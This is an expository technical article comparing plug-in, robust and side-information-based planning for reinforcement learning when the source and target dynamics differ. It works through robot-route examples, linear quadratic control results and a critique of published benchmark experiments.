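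The gain in case A is much larger than the loss in case B, and this isn't specific to the two numbers chosen. Whatever the true probability, the plug-in plan with ten trials loses at most about 0.36 on average, while a planner who always takes the long route loses up to 4. The plug-in plan's largest losses occur when the true probability is near 0.72, where the short route is modestly better but the trials often fail to show it.

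These averages leave out the trial trips themselves. In case B the trials earn 50, while ten trips by the long route would have earned 60. The planner loses 10 to learn that the long route was right, and still does slightly worse afterward than the worst-case planner. If a failed trip could wreck the robot, the losses from the trials might exceed any later gain from the short route.

### States and actions that the data miss

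The example assumes that someone sends the robot down the short route. Often the target data come from a policy already in use, and if that policy always takes the long route, no amount of its data will help estimate the short one. The planner's choice then depends on the default row. If the default is the source's row, the planner earns 6 in case A and 5 in case B, the same as with no target data. If the default gives success and failure equal probabilities, the planner earns 6 in both cases.

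In larger problems, equal probabilities can do less obvious harm by making an untried action look like a jump to an average state. That jump looks attractive from a poor state, so the plan may favor the actions the planner knows least about. Some actions can go untried even when the data have no systematic gap. If 2,000 transitions fall at random on 480 rows, about seven rows get none.

The data can also include an action but miss some of its possible outcomes. In the corridor with the stairwell, the robot falls with probability 0.1 in the target, and moving forward has an expected value of 8.8. The probability that ten trials include no fall is 0.35. When that happens, the estimated row gives falling a probability of zero, and the estimated value lies between 9 and 10.

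The plug-in plan loses value when the estimate undervalues the target's best policy or overvalues the plan itself. The first error depends only on the rows the best policy uses, so it is small if the data cover those rows well. The second depends on the rows the chosen plan uses, which are unknown until after planning, so the plain method needs accurate rows nearly everywhere. Pessimism about estimation error, which the next section covers, relaxes this requirement.

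### A plan that exploits errors in the estimate

The planner picks the policy with the highest estimated value, and a high estimate can come from luck. In case B, the planner takes the short route only after seven or more successes, so the predicted value is at least 7, but the value earned is 5. Averaged over all possible trials, the predicted value is 6.24 and the value earned is 5.83, even though each route's estimate is correct on average.

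The problem grows with the number of options. Suppose the building has 20 short routes, each with a success probability of 0.5, and the robot tries each one ten times. With probability 0.98, at least one route succeeds seven or more times. The planner then picks the route with the most successes, estimates its value at about 7.9, and earns 5 when it could have had 6. With 100 trials of each route, the planner still makes this mistake about 30% of the time. A long task offers far more than 20 policies, although their estimated values aren't independent, because they share rows.

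### A target that moves

All the bounds so far assume that the target does not change between gathering the data and running the plan. If builders block the corridor after the trials in case A and its success probability drops to 0.5, the plan earns about 5, and more trials would only have made the planner more confident in the short route.

Gradual change limits how much old data the planner should use. Suppose the success probability is near 0.5 and falls by 0.002 a day, and the robot makes one trip a day. An average over the last n days lags behind the current probability by about 0.001n, and its standard error is about 0.5/√n. The combined error is smallest at n = 50, where it is about 0.09. Using 200 days raises it to 0.20. The robot would have to make more trips per day to get the error below 0.09, because waiting longer doesn't help. A source-centred set with a radius of 0.1 would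 compare well with that if the source were close to the target, and the error of a fixed simulator would grow by at most 0.002 a day.

### Linear quadratic control

Control theorists have compared the two approaches in more detail for one class of problems with continuous states. In the linear quadratic regulator, the state x and the action u are lists of numbers, and the next state is

Ax + Bu + noise

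with fixed matrices A and B. The cost at each step is a quadratic function of x and u, and the aim is to minimise the long-run average cost. When A and B are known, the best policy is u = Kx, with a matrix K that follows from a standard equation. Control theorists call the plug-in plan certainty equivalence: estimate A and B by least squares, then compute K as though the estimates were exact.

These problems are harsher than the finite ones because a poor K can fail to stabilise the system, in which case the state grows without limit and the average cost is infinite.

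Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, estimate A and B from repeated short experiments and calculate limits ε_A and ε_B on the errors. They then choose a controller that is certain to stabilise every system within those limits, and that minimises an upper bound on the worst-case cost. This is a worst-case plan on an estimate-centred set. Its cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by a fraction of at most

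5(ε_A + ε_B‖K‖)Ψ

where K is the best controller for the true system, ‖K‖ is its size, and Ψ measures how strongly disturbances can build up under it. The result holds when (ε_A + ε_B‖K‖)Ψ is at most 1/5, so the guarantee begins at double the optimal cost and improves in proportion to the model error. The error shrinks like 1/√N with N experiments, and so does this bound.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that, once the estimation error is small enough, the plug-in controller's excess cost is at most a constant times the square of the error, so the bound shrinks like 1/N. Four times as much data cuts this bound to a quarter but only halves the bound of Dean and colleagues.

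K changes smoothly with the model, so a small model error moves K by a proportional amount. The cost is a smooth function of K and has zero slope at the best K, so this small move raises the cost by an amount proportional to the square of the move, and therefore to the square of the model error.

"Small enough" is a serious condition, as a one-dimensional example shows. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, consider a system with x′ = 1.05x + u + noise and a cost of x² + 1000u² per step. Action is expensive, so the best controller acts only a little more than it must to keep the state from growing. Fujinami and colleagues point out that a planner who estimates the coefficient as 1.01 gets a controller that fails to stabilise the system. Solving the same equations for other estimates gives:

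| Estimated coefficient (true value 1.05) | Cost above the minimum |
|---|---|
| 1.0475 | 0.2% |
| 1.045 | 0.8% |
| 1.04 | 3.9% |
| 1.03 | 26% |
| 1.02 | 193% |
| 1.01 | infinite |
| 1.06 | 2.2% |
| 1.09 | 21% |

For the smallest errors, doubling the error roughly quadruples the extra cost, as the theory predicts. For larger underestimates the cost rises much faster, while an overestimate of 0.04 adds only 21%. A pessimistic planner can use this asymmetry. If the estimate is 1.01 and is known to be accurate to within 0.05, the planner can design for 1.06, the top of the range. The resulting controller's cost is 2.2% higher than the best controller's, while the plug-in controller's cost is infinite.

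Dean and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations of a slightly unstable system with three state variables. They repeated the estimation 100 times. With 60 experiments per repetition, the plug-in controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100. In those repetitions, it often outperformed the robust controllers. The plug-in calculation did not reveal the failures, although a planner can run a separate stability check. The robust calculation has no solution when the error limits are too wide, so the planner can see that the data are insufficient.

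Dean and colleagues also tried a compromise, minimising the cost on the estimated model while requiring only that the controller stabilise every system within the error limits. The resulting controllers performed nearly ten times better than those that minimised the worst-case bound. Mania and colleagues explain that this works when errors are small because the stability requirement then no longer restricts the choice of controller, and the method returns the plug-in controller.

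The slower 1/√N rate for worst-case design comes at least partly from the earlier analysis. Fujinami and colleagues prove that a robust controller can also achieve a rate of 1/N. Their controller minimises the largest excess cost over a confidence region around the estimate, whereas the usual robust design minimises the largest cost. Its bound is still weaker than the plug-in bound, because it multiplies the number of parameters by the largest contribution from an error in any one of them, while the plug-in bound adds up the contributions. They believe that this gap is real, and their simulations support them, but they have not proved that a robust controller must be slower.

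Their main result is a proof that domain randomisation can match the plug-in controller's rate, including how it depends on the system, up to constant factors. No method can achieve a better rate. They draw simulators uniformly from the confidence region around the estimate, rather than from a fixed range, and choose the controller with the lowest average cost. The region shrinks as data accumulate, so the average stays close to the estimate.

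When data are scarce, domain randomisation does better in simulations than in theory. The proof requires more experiments for domain randomisation than for the plug-in controller, but in simulations of the three-variable system that Dean and colleagues used, both the randomised and the robust controllers achieved stability with fewer experiments than the plug-in controller. The randomised controller then improved faster than the robust one and eventually matched the plug-in controller. On a simulated pendulum, which is nonlinear, the randomised controller also outperformed the plug-in controller when data were scarce.

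The conditions in these proofs are sufficient but can be much stricter than necessary. For the one-dimensional system above, a general theorem guarantees that one controller will stabilise all systems within 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the true coefficient. Fujinami and colleagues show directly that the distance can be 0.75. A more important limitation is their assumption that the true system is linear and that the estimated model can represent it exactly. They note that much of domain randomisation's success in robotics may come from its tolerance of models with the wrong form, which their theory doesn't address.

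### Why discrete choices behave differently

The squared rate depends on a controller that can change by small amounts. A planner choosing between two routes can't adjust its route slightly when the estimate changes slightly. Its loss is zero if the estimate is on the correct side of 0.6, and the full difference between the routes if it is on the wrong side.

This can make the plug-in plan better or worse than the squared rate implies. In case B, an error below 0.1 causes no loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a larger error in the harmful direction is at most exp(−0.02n) after n trials, so the average loss eventually shrinks much faster than 1/n.

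But suppose the true probability is just above 0.6 − e, and an error of e pushes the estimate just above 0.6. The planner then takes the short route and loses almost 10e, which is proportional to the error, not its square. The largest average loss over all possible targets therefore shrinks only like 1/√n, from about 0.36 with ten trials to about 0.03 with a thousand. The hardest targets change with n, because with more data only closer decisions remain in doubt. Finite decision processes have many such choices, one in every state, so a planner can rely on the squared rate only where small changes in the model change the policy's actions only slightly.

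## Using the source to estimate the target with less data

The simplest form of direct estimation uses only target data. But a planner with ten trials of each action in the target often also has a million source transitions and can ask an engineer who knows roughly what changed. Either the source data or the engineer's knowledge could make the estimate more accurate without more target trials.

### Fitting the counts within limits

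Awad and colleagues estimate the target's row for each state and action by constrained maximum likelihood. Let N(s′) be the number of times that next state s′ followed in the target data. The estimated row q is the solution of

maximise { sum over s′ of N(s′) · ln q(s′) }, subject to the side information

Without side information, the solution is the observed frequencies. With it, the planner gets the row that makes the data most probable among all rows compatible with what the planner knows about the change. Awad and colleagues propose four constraints:

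| Side information | Constraint on q | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | q lies within d of the source row | tolerances on friction, payload or motor strength |
| Moment | the average of some feature under q lies within β of its average under the source row | limits on average speed or energy loss |
| Density ratio | q(s′) ≤ B × the source's probability of s′ | a limit on how much likelier an outcome can become |
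| Few changed parameters | q belongs to a family of rows with parameters θ, and only d₀ of the parameters differ from the source | a robot with the same joints but a new payload |

The corridor with the stairwell is small enough to work by hand. The robot stays, advances or falls with probabilities (0.2, 0.8, 0) in the source and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) in the target. Suppose ten target trials give four stays, five advances and one fall. The engineer knows that the target row lies within 0.1 of the source row in total variation. The observed frequencies, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), are 0.3 away, so they break this limit. Two steps give the constrained estimate:

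1. The data contain fewer advances than the source predicts and more stays and falls. The best fit therefore uses the whole allowance of 0.1 to lower the probability of advancing from 0.8 to 0.7.
2. Staying and falling share the other 0.3. The likelihood is highest when they share it in proportion to their counts, 4 to 1, which gives 0.24 and 0.06.

The estimate is (0.24, 0.70, 0.06). It is 0.04 from the target, while the source is 0.1 away and the observed frequencies are 0.2 away.

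A smaller distance doesn't guarantee a better value estimate. With the earlier future values of 9 for staying, 10 for advancing and 0 for falling, the target row is worth 8.8. The frequencies give 8.6, which is closer than the constrained estimate's 9.16. The ten trials happened to contain the same share of falls as the target row, and the constraint pulled that share down towards the source's zero.

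A moment constraint can be just as effective if the planner picks the right feature. Suppose the engineer knows that the slippery floor doesn't affect how often the robot stays put. The feature is then 1 for staying and 0 otherwise, and β is 0. The estimate keeps the source's 0.2 for staying and splits the other 0.8 between advancing and falling in the ratio 5 to 1. This gives (0.20, 0.67, 0.13), which is 0.03 from the target.

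The density-ratio constraint fails in this corridor because it rules out any outcome to which the source gives probability zero. Once the data include a fall, every row that satisfies the constraint gives the data probability zero, so none is a usable estimate. If the planner first raises the source's probability of a fall to 0.001, the cap B must be at least 100 to allow the target's 0.1. A single cap of 100 for all outcomes has no effect, because the observed frequencies already satisfy it. Separate caps are much stronger. With a cap of 1 for staying and 100 for falling, the estimate equals the target, (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). But an engineer who can supply those two caps already knows the target row almost completely.

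To illustrate the assumption that few parameters have changed, let x be the chance that a move turns into a slide down the stairs. The row is then (0.2, 0.8(1 − x), 0.8x), with x = 0 in the source and 0.125 in the target. One slide in six moves gives an estimate of 1/6 for x, which produces the same row as the moment constraint. Awad and colleagues' formula fits each state and action separately, so it doesn't use the fact that the whole building may have the same flooring. A planner who believes that x is the same in 50 cells can add up their log-likelihoods and fit a single x to all the data. With ten trials per cell, this reduces the standard error of x from about 0.12 to 0.017. It also fills in the rows of cells that the robot has never visited.

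### What the side information is worth

The Cramér-Rao bound is a standard lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate. Awad and colleagues work out how much it falls when the planner knows a moment exactly. For the corridor's target row and n trials, the variances of the three estimated probabilities add up to at least 0.46/n without side information, and at least 0.175/n if the planner knows the probability of staying. The same accuracy then takes 62% fewer trials.

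This calculation assumes exact knowledge, but the estimator normally uses a range, which helps only when the observed frequencies fall outside it. The proof that the constrained estimate converges to the target assumes that the target lies strictly inside the range. With enough data, the observed frequencies then fall inside it too, and the constrained and unconstrained estimates coincide. Correct side information with some slack therefore helps when there are only ten trials, but it no longer changes the estimate after ten million.

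The proof doesn't cover a target exactly on the limit, as in the corridor with d = 0.1, but a different argument does. The target row satisfies the constraint, so the constrained estimate fits the data at least as well, meaning that its Kullback-Leibler distance from the observed frequencies is no larger than the target row's. The target row's distance shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so the estimate's does too, and the estimate converges to the target row.

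For small samples, Awad and colleagues offer another bound, which is that the estimate and the target are at most 2d apart if both lie within d of the source. This is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer the estimate to the source, which is at most d from the target. A single misleading trial can put the estimate the full 2d away. For example, suppose d = 0.1, the target is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the only trial was a stay. The estimate would then be (0.3, 0.7, 0), which is 0.2 from the target, twice as far as the source is.

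### When the side information is wrong

If the limits exclude the target, more data cannot correct the estimate. Suppose the engineer in the corridor believes that d is 0.05, when the true distance is 0.1. The ten trials then give (0.20, 0.75, 0.05). Ten million trials with the target's true proportions give the same row, which has half the true probability of a fall. The same happens if a planner fixes a parameter that has changed. The estimate converges to the best-fitting row in the family instead of the target.

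Limits that are too wide do less harm than limits that are too tight. With d = 0.5, the constraint has no effect and the planner just uses the observed frequencies. A planner who is unsure of d is therefore better off choosing a larger value. The data can also show that a limit is too tight. With d = 0.05, the probability of a fall can't exceed 0.05, so 100 falls in 1,000 trials would be strong evidence against the engineer's limit.

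Limits estimated from the target data don't add information. Awad and colleagues suggest that the planner can estimate B from paired source and target samples when no physical limit is available, but the planner already needs those samples to estimate the row itself.

### Reusing source transitions

Instead of using the source to limit the estimate, a planner can treat source transitions as extra data after correcting for the change. Importance weighting gives each source transition the weight

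w = target probability of s′ / source probability of s′

so that outcomes more common in the target count for more. In case A of the two-route example, where the short route succeeds with probability 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target, successes get a weight of 1.8 and failures 0.2. The weighted average reward in the source is then 0.5 × 1.8 × 10 = 9, the short route's true value in the target.

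To compute the weight of 1.8, however, the planner must already know the 0.9 that it wanted to estimate. Weighting saves target data only if the weights follow a pattern across many states, so that the planner can infer the weights in some states from trials in others. Tirinzoni and colleagues (2018) estimate the weights with Gaussian processes, which fit smooth functions to scattered data. According to Awad and colleagues, using Gaussian processes limits the method in problems with discrete states or noise that isn't Gaussian. Unequal weights also make the source data less informative, so 1,000 source transitions in case A provide only about as much information as 610 equally weighted ones.

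Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) change the rewards instead. Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, describe how the method works. The planner trains two classifiers to guess whether data come from the source or the target. One sees the state, action and next state, and the other sees only the state and action. Subtracting their log-odds in favour of the target leaves

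Δr = ln(target probability of s′) − ln(source probability of s′)

The planner adds Δr to the reward of each source transition and trains a policy in the source. The second classifier is needed because the two data sets may contain different states and actions, and its log-odds correct for that difference.

Averaged over source transitions, Δr is never positive. It equals minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the source row from the target row, so it penalises actions whose outcomes have changed, whether for better or worse. In case A, the short route's average correction is −0.51, which lowers its score in the source from 5 to 4.49, so the planner takes the long route and misses the 9 available in the target. In case B, where the source is too optimistic, the short route's score falls only from 8 to 7.81, so the planner still takes it and earns 5 in the target. Multiplying the correction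 by 11 would fix case B, but no positive multiple fixes case A. Like worst-case planning, reward correction therefore steers the policy away from mismatches without exploiting the favourable ones.

Both methods have a serious problem when the target allows transitions that the source lacks, a condition Le Pham Van and colleagues call deficient support. No source transition in the corridor ends in a fall, so reweighting the source data cannot account for falls. If the planner resamples by weight from the transitions in which the robot stays or advances, it estimates the value of moving forward at 9.78, compared with 9.8 in the source and 8.8 in the target. Reward correction subtracts only 0.11 on average, and would subtract the same amount even if the fall destroyed the robot.

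Le Pham Van and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots by adding noise to every movement, with noise ranges that only partly overlapped between source and target. As the overlap shrank, both importance weighting and reward correction performed significantly worse. Their method, DADS, first resamples source transitions to favour those likely in the target. It then blends pairs of source and target transitions into artificial ones, which can fall where the source has no data, and finally corrects the rewards. DADS did better than training in the source and fine-tuning in the target in nine of the twelve combinations of robot and overlap.

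Blending works best in continuous spaces such as joint positions, where the midpoint between two positions is another position. In a grid, the midpoint between the next cell and the foot of the stairs may be inside a wall. Le Pham Van and colleagues acknowledge that blending can produce transitions that the target doesn't allow. Resampling reduces this risk by discarding unlikely source transitions first, but they found that resampling too strongly towards the target hurt performance, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the blends.

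Wen and colleagues (2024) filter the source data. Awad and colleagues describe the method as ranking source transitions by a measure of mismatch based on mutual information and keeping the best-matching ones. This can remove misleading transitions but not add missing ones. Every source transition in the corridor is also possible in the target, so a filter that scores transitions individually is unlikely to drop any of them, and the fall is still missing from the data.

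### What source data cannot do

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far source data can reduce the number of target samples in principle. Their planner has a source data set and can explore the target in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. It wants a policy within ε of the best. They prove that in the worst case it needs on the order of

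H³SA/ε²

target samples, the same as a planner with no source data at all. Source data can improve this by at most a constant factor.

The result holds even if the planner knows that the target lies within a total variation distance α of the source, provided α is at least 48ε/H². For episodes of ten steps and ε = 0.02, this threshold is about 0.01. If α is below ε/H², or 0.0002, the simulation lemma shows that the source's best policy is already good enough. The two thresholds differ only by a constant factor, so knowing only the size of the mismatch rarely changes the order of the data requirement. Awad and colleagues' distance constraint is subject to the same limit, though it can still save a useful share of the trials.

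The proof uses problems in which a process moves from each starting state to either a good or a bad absorbing state. In each starting state, one action makes the good outcome slightly more likely. Qu and colleagues also define a version in which all actions are equally good. If that version is the source, no number of source transitions can reveal which action is better in the target. The two-route example has the same difficulty if the short route succeeds with probability 0.6 in the source and either 0.55 or 0.65 in the target. A planner could then learn from a million source trips that the decision is close, but not which route is better in the target.

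Source data help much more if the planner knows something about the form of the change. Qu and colleagues assume that each row is either identical in both environments or differs by at least β in total variation, and that for every state-action pair in the target, some policy reaches it with probability at least σ. Their algorithm, HySRL, explores the target until it has estimated every row to within β/4. If the source estimates are equally accurate, the two estimates of a row differ by at most β/2 if the row is unchanged and by at least β/2 if it has changed, so HySRL can use β/2 as the threshold. It then uses source data for the unchanged rows and explores only the changed ones.

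With plenty of source data for every row, the number of target samples is at most on the order of

H³ · (number of changed rows)/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)²

The added term on the right accounts for the data needed to find out which rows changed. It doesn't depend on ε, so it matters less as the required accuracy increases. If it is too large compared with the amount of data the source could save, HySRL learns from the target alone.

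Identifying the changed rows can take many samples. Qu and colleagues tested HySRL on a grid with 16 states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, where three states in the target became traps that the robot could not leave. If nothing else differed, 12 of the 64 rows changed. With β = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, the bound for identifying them is 256 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The source data then reduce the total only if ε is below about 0.04, on a scale where an episode can earn up to 20. In the experiment, HySRL did much better than this bound and found the best policy after about a million target samples. A leading method without source data converged more slowly.

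The planner also has to know β. In another test, Qu and colleagues set β to 0.45 when its true value was between 0.05 and 0.4. HySRL lost only a little performance and still did better than the method without source data, but its guarantee no longer applies when β is set too high. HySRL can then classify a slightly changed row as unchanged and keep the source's version, which later exploration never corrects.

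### A set around the estimate

The improved estimate still contains errors, and a planner can guard against them with an uncertainty set centred on it. The earlier bound, 2γr/(1 − γ)², still applies if the set covers the target, so the new centre lowers it only by allowing a smaller radius r.

Awad and colleagues prove three bounds for this kind of plan. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the estimated and true target rows, and suppose the planner uses the same radius around the estimate as around the target. Theorem 1 shows that the plan's worst-case value around the estimate differs from the best possible worst-case value around the target by at most 2δ/(1 − γ)². Theorem 2 gives the bound on the plan's loss stated in the previous section, 4δ/(1 − γ)².

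Both bounds shrink in proportion to δ, so a better estimate gives a better guarantee. But they are often too large to be informative. With γ = 0.9, no policy can have a return above 10, and Theorem 2's bound exceeds 10 unless δ is below 0.025. For five possible next states, the formula of Weissman and colleagues requires about 5,100 trials per row to ensure that δ is this small. With γ = 0.99, keeping the bound below the maximum return requires about 512,000.

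Theorem 7 covers the case of few changed parameters. It assumes that changing the parameters by some amount, measured as the sum of the absolute changes, moves a row by at most L times that amount. Awad and colleagues then choose the radius

R = L · C · √(d₀/n)

where n is the number of trials per row, d₀ is the number of changed parameters and C is a constant. They state that the set then contains the target with high probability, and that the loss is at most R/(1 − γ)². If only two of 50 parameters changed, this radius is a fifth of what it would be if all 50 had.

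One of several gaps in the argument is that the proof of the paper's Lemma 6 cites only the consistency of maximum likelihood to obtain the rate √(d₀/n). Consistency means that the error goes to zero as n grows, but it could shrink much more slowly than this rate, for example like 1/ln n. The rate does hold under standard conditions, such as a smooth likelihood and enough information in the data about every free parameter. The lemma should state these conditions because C depends on them, and a planner can't compute the radius without knowing C.

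An appendix to the same paper gives the error as d₀/√n instead of √(d₀/n), probably because the two passages measure parameter error differently. The usual rate of √(d₀/n) applies to the square root of the sum of squared errors. The theorem's assumption uses the sum of absolute errors, which can be √d₀ times larger, giving d₀/√n. The two formulas differ by a factor of 1.4 for two changed parameters and 10 for 100. Knowing that few parameters changed is valuable under either formula.

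Theorem 7 also omits a factor of four. Combining Lemma 6 with Theorem 2, as its proof does, would give 4R/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.02, the loss bound is then 8 instead of 2. The theorem also measures the loss by the worst case over a set of radius R around the target, although R describes the planner's ignorance, so the standard of comparison changes as data accumulate and the set shrinks. The formula isn't ready for setting a radius in practice, though these gaps don't undermine the main idea that side information can justify a smaller set.

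A planner can also use the side information a second time, to narrow the uncertainty set around the estimate. In the corridor, a ball of radius 0.1 around the estimate (0.24, 0.70, 0.06) contains rows in which the robot falls with probability 0.16, and its worst case is worth 8.16. The engineer's limit allows a fall probability of at most 0.1. If the planner guards only against rows in this ball that also meet the engineer's limit, the worst case is worth 8.8, which is the target's value. The source-centred ball alone gives the same 8.8 here, because the target is its worst row. In general, the worst case over the combined set is worth at least as much as the worst case over either ball, and the combined set remains rectangular, so robust value iteration still works.

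### Estimation error and later change

A radius around the estimate can serve two purposes. It can cover sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, or it can cover changes in the target after the planner has collected the data, which more data can't reduce. Wang, Sun and Zou, in *A Unified Principle of Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, handle both with a single set around the observed frequencies. Its radius for each state and action is

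R + κ

where R covers the change between data collection and use, and κ covers sampling error. R comes from knowledge of the environment, while κ is larger for state-action pairs with fewer records.

Case A shows the difference between them. Suppose 90% of the trial trips down the short route succeed. With R = 0, the planner takes the short route only if κ is below 0.3, so that the worst-case success probability stays above 0.6. A 95% Hoeffding radius, √(ln 40/(2n)), first drops below 0.3 at 21 trials. (A planner who guards only against overestimating the probability needs 17.) If the success probability could later drop by up to R, the planner needs more trials:

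| Possible later drop, R | Trials needed to choose the short route |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 47 |
| 0.2 | 185 |
| 0.3 or more | no number is enough |

A planner who uses one fixed radius to allow for both sampling error and later change will usually get one of them wrong. A radius of 0.1 doesn't cover the sampling error after ten trials, but after 10,000 trials nearly all of it is an allowance for later change, which may be unnecessary if the target is stable.

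The same formula applies to a planner who has only source data. R then has to cover the mismatch between source and target, and κ covers the error in estimating the source. The total is at least as large as the radius of a set centred on the source would be if the source were known perfectly.

### Does pessimism make good use of limited data?

A set around the estimate makes the planner wait for evidence before it chooses an uncertain option. Waiting can be more harmful than an occasional mistake. The following averages compare the plug-in plan with a plan that uses a 95% Hoeffding radius, leaving out the trial trips themselves:

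| Trials | Case A, plug-in | Case A, set around the estimate | Case B, plug-in | Case B, set around the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.96 | 6.00 | 5.83 | 6.00 |
| 21 | 9.00 | 7.95 | 5.81 | 6.00 |
| 50 | 9.00 | 8.97 | 5.94 | 6.00 |

With ten trials, the radius is 0.43, so the cautious planner takes the long route even if all ten trips succeed. It gains 0.17 in case B and loses almost 3 in case A. Across all true success probabilities, the plug-in plan's average loss with 50 trials is at most about 0.14, while the cautious plan's can reach about 1.1. A planner who wants high earnings and has no special reason to fear the short route should use the plug-in plan here.

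Part of the problem is the demand that the set contain the true kernel. Wang, Xiong and Zou (2024), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this can be overly pessimistic and isn't necessary. The planner needs only that the worst-case value over the set is no higher, or hardly higher, than the true value. They compare two radii for learning from a fixed data set, both without any later change. When the set has to contain the true kernel, the number of samples needed is on the order of

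S²C/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

where C measures how poorly the data cover a good policy. With a smaller radius chosen to control only the value, it is on the order of

SC/((1 − γ)³ε²)

once ε is small enough. The ratio between them is S/(1 − γ), or 2,400 for 240 states and γ = 0.9. No method can improve on the smaller figure by more than constant and logarithmic factors when high accuracy is required.

Wang, Sun and Zou give explicit radii of both kinds for total variation. With N records of a state-action pair and a failure probability of δ, the radii are √(S ln(SA/δ)/(2N)) and ln(SA/δ)/N. For five states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and 100 records, they are 0.36 and 0.05. If we apply the smaller kind of radius to case A, counting two outcomes and two actions, the planner starts taking the short route at 15 trials instead of 21.

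Pessimism is much more useful when the data cover some options well and others poorly. Suppose a building has one short route that succeeded in 80 of 100 trips and 20 others that the robot tried only twice each. If each of those 20 has a true success rate of 0.5, then with probability 0.997 at least one has a perfect record. The plug-in planner chooses such a route, estimates its value as 10, and earns 5 on average. A pessimistic planner, using radii that hold jointly for all 21 routes with 95% confidence, assigns a worst-case value of 6.2 to the well-tested route and 0 to each of the others. It therefore chooses the well-tested route, which earns 8 on average if its true success rate is 0.8.

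In this situation, the planner needs good data only on the actions that a good policy uses, because actions with few records automatically get low value estimates. Wang, Xiong and Zou go further with actions that nobody has tried, giving them a reward of 0 and assuming that no later reward follows, so their estimated value is 0. The coefficient C depends only on the state-action pairs that the comparison policy visits. If that policy spends a tenth of its time on a pair that makes up a hundredth of the records, C can be as high as 10, and the amount of data required grows in proportion to C.

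Data coverage is harder to achieve when the plan must allow for later changes in the environment. Wang, Sun and Zou require records of every state-action pair that the comparison policy visits under any model in the set of possible later environments, not just under the present one. A lack of such records is the information deficit that Ghosh and colleagues describe for source data.

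## Experiments that compare the approaches

Few experiments directly compare a worst-case plan built around the source model with a plan based on target data. Awad and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running their constrained estimator on six small tasks with an uncertainty set centred on the source model as a baseline. Other researchers have tested worst-case planning without target data, or used a simulator to fill gaps in the target data. In each case, the design of the test strongly affects what the result means.

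### Six small tasks with a known target

The six tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems. Three take place on grids: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, walking along a cliff, and driving a taxi that collects and delivers a passenger. The other three are control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and holding a pendulum upright. Awad and colleagues divided angles, positions and speeds into a few levels each, so that every task has a finite number of states. They then wrote down a source kernel and a target kernel for each task. Their formulas imply these mismatches:

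| Task | States | Mismatch | Radius of the source-centred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 16 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Cliff Walking | 38 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Taxi | 108 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Cart Pole | 240 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Acrobot | 144 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Pendulum | 240 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The test scores a robust plan by its worst value over a ball of radius 0.1 around the true target. The baseline's uncertainty set is centred on the source, so its radius is 0.1 larger than the mismatch in order to cover that ball. The test also has an ordinary version, in which plans have no uncertainty set and are scored by their value in the target.

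The estimators received between 1 and 10,000 target samples for each state and action. For Cart Pole, which has two actions, that is between 480 and 4.8 million transitions in total. The reported scores are averages over all states and 20 runs.

On Cart Pole, side information clearly improved on the plug-in plan in both versions of the test. The plug-in plan started from equal probabilities, while the other estimates started from the source's rows, so Awad and colleagues also tried starting the plug-in plan from the source. Side information still did better. The best variant capped the ratio of target to source probability separately for each next state. It also beat two learning methods that used only target samples (Q-learning and fitted Q-iteration) and two that also used source data (importance weighting and the data filter of Wen and colleagues). The source-centred baseline performed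 poorly on the robust score. Trends were similar on the other five tasks.

These results support planning around an estimate of the target, but the side information was unrealistically accurate because Awad and colleagues computed every limit from the true source and target kernels. The distance limit was the exact distance between the source and target rows, and the moment limit was the exact difference in the feature's average.

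The caps in the best variant reveal even more. For each next state, the cap on the ratio was

(target probability / source probability) + 1

Multiplying by the source probability turns this into a limit on the estimated probability, equal to the target probability plus the source probability. A planner who has the caps and the source model can therefore subtract the source probability from this limit and recover the target kernel exactly, without any samples. The estimator uses the caps only as upper limits and doesn't do this subtraction. But its inputs still contained the answer, while the methods it outperformed had to learn it from data, so the result gives little indication of how the estimator would perform with an engineer's rough limits.

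One rival, the importance-weighting method, also had privileged information, because it received the true weights instead of estimating them as it normally does. Every next state has a positive probability in both environments, so with the true weights and enough source data this method could learn the target's dynamics to any desired accuracy. Its accuracy therefore depends on the amount of source data, which Awad and colleagues don't state. In Frozen Lake, the weights are so unequal that 1,000 source transitions provide about as much information as 320 equally weighted ones.

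### What the kernels represent

The grid tasks involve an unusual kind of change. In Frozen Lake's source, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.12 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.27. In the target, these probabilities are 0.58 and 0.25. An agent that learned in the source to steer left in order to go right would have to unlearn this in the target. In the other two grids, moves are more likely to go forwards than backwards in the source, and theT target reverses this. In the taxi task, the ratio changes from four to one in favour of forwards to four to one in favour of backwards. A new floor or a heavier payload rarely reverses directions in this way, and a source model with reversed directions is a poor centre for any uncertainty set.

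The control tasks use randomly constructed transitions instead of the physics of poles and pendulums. For each state and action, Awad and colleagues picked two states at random. Once scaled to add up to one, as the paper specifies, the probabilities of moving to these two states are 0.10 and 0.40 in the source, and 0.40 and 0.10 in the target. In both environments, the remaining half is spread evenly over all other states. The formulas also contain a parameter that is 0.6 in the source and 0.7 in the target, but it cancels in the scaling. This construction is why the mismatch is 0.30 in all three tasks and the baseline's radius is 0.40.

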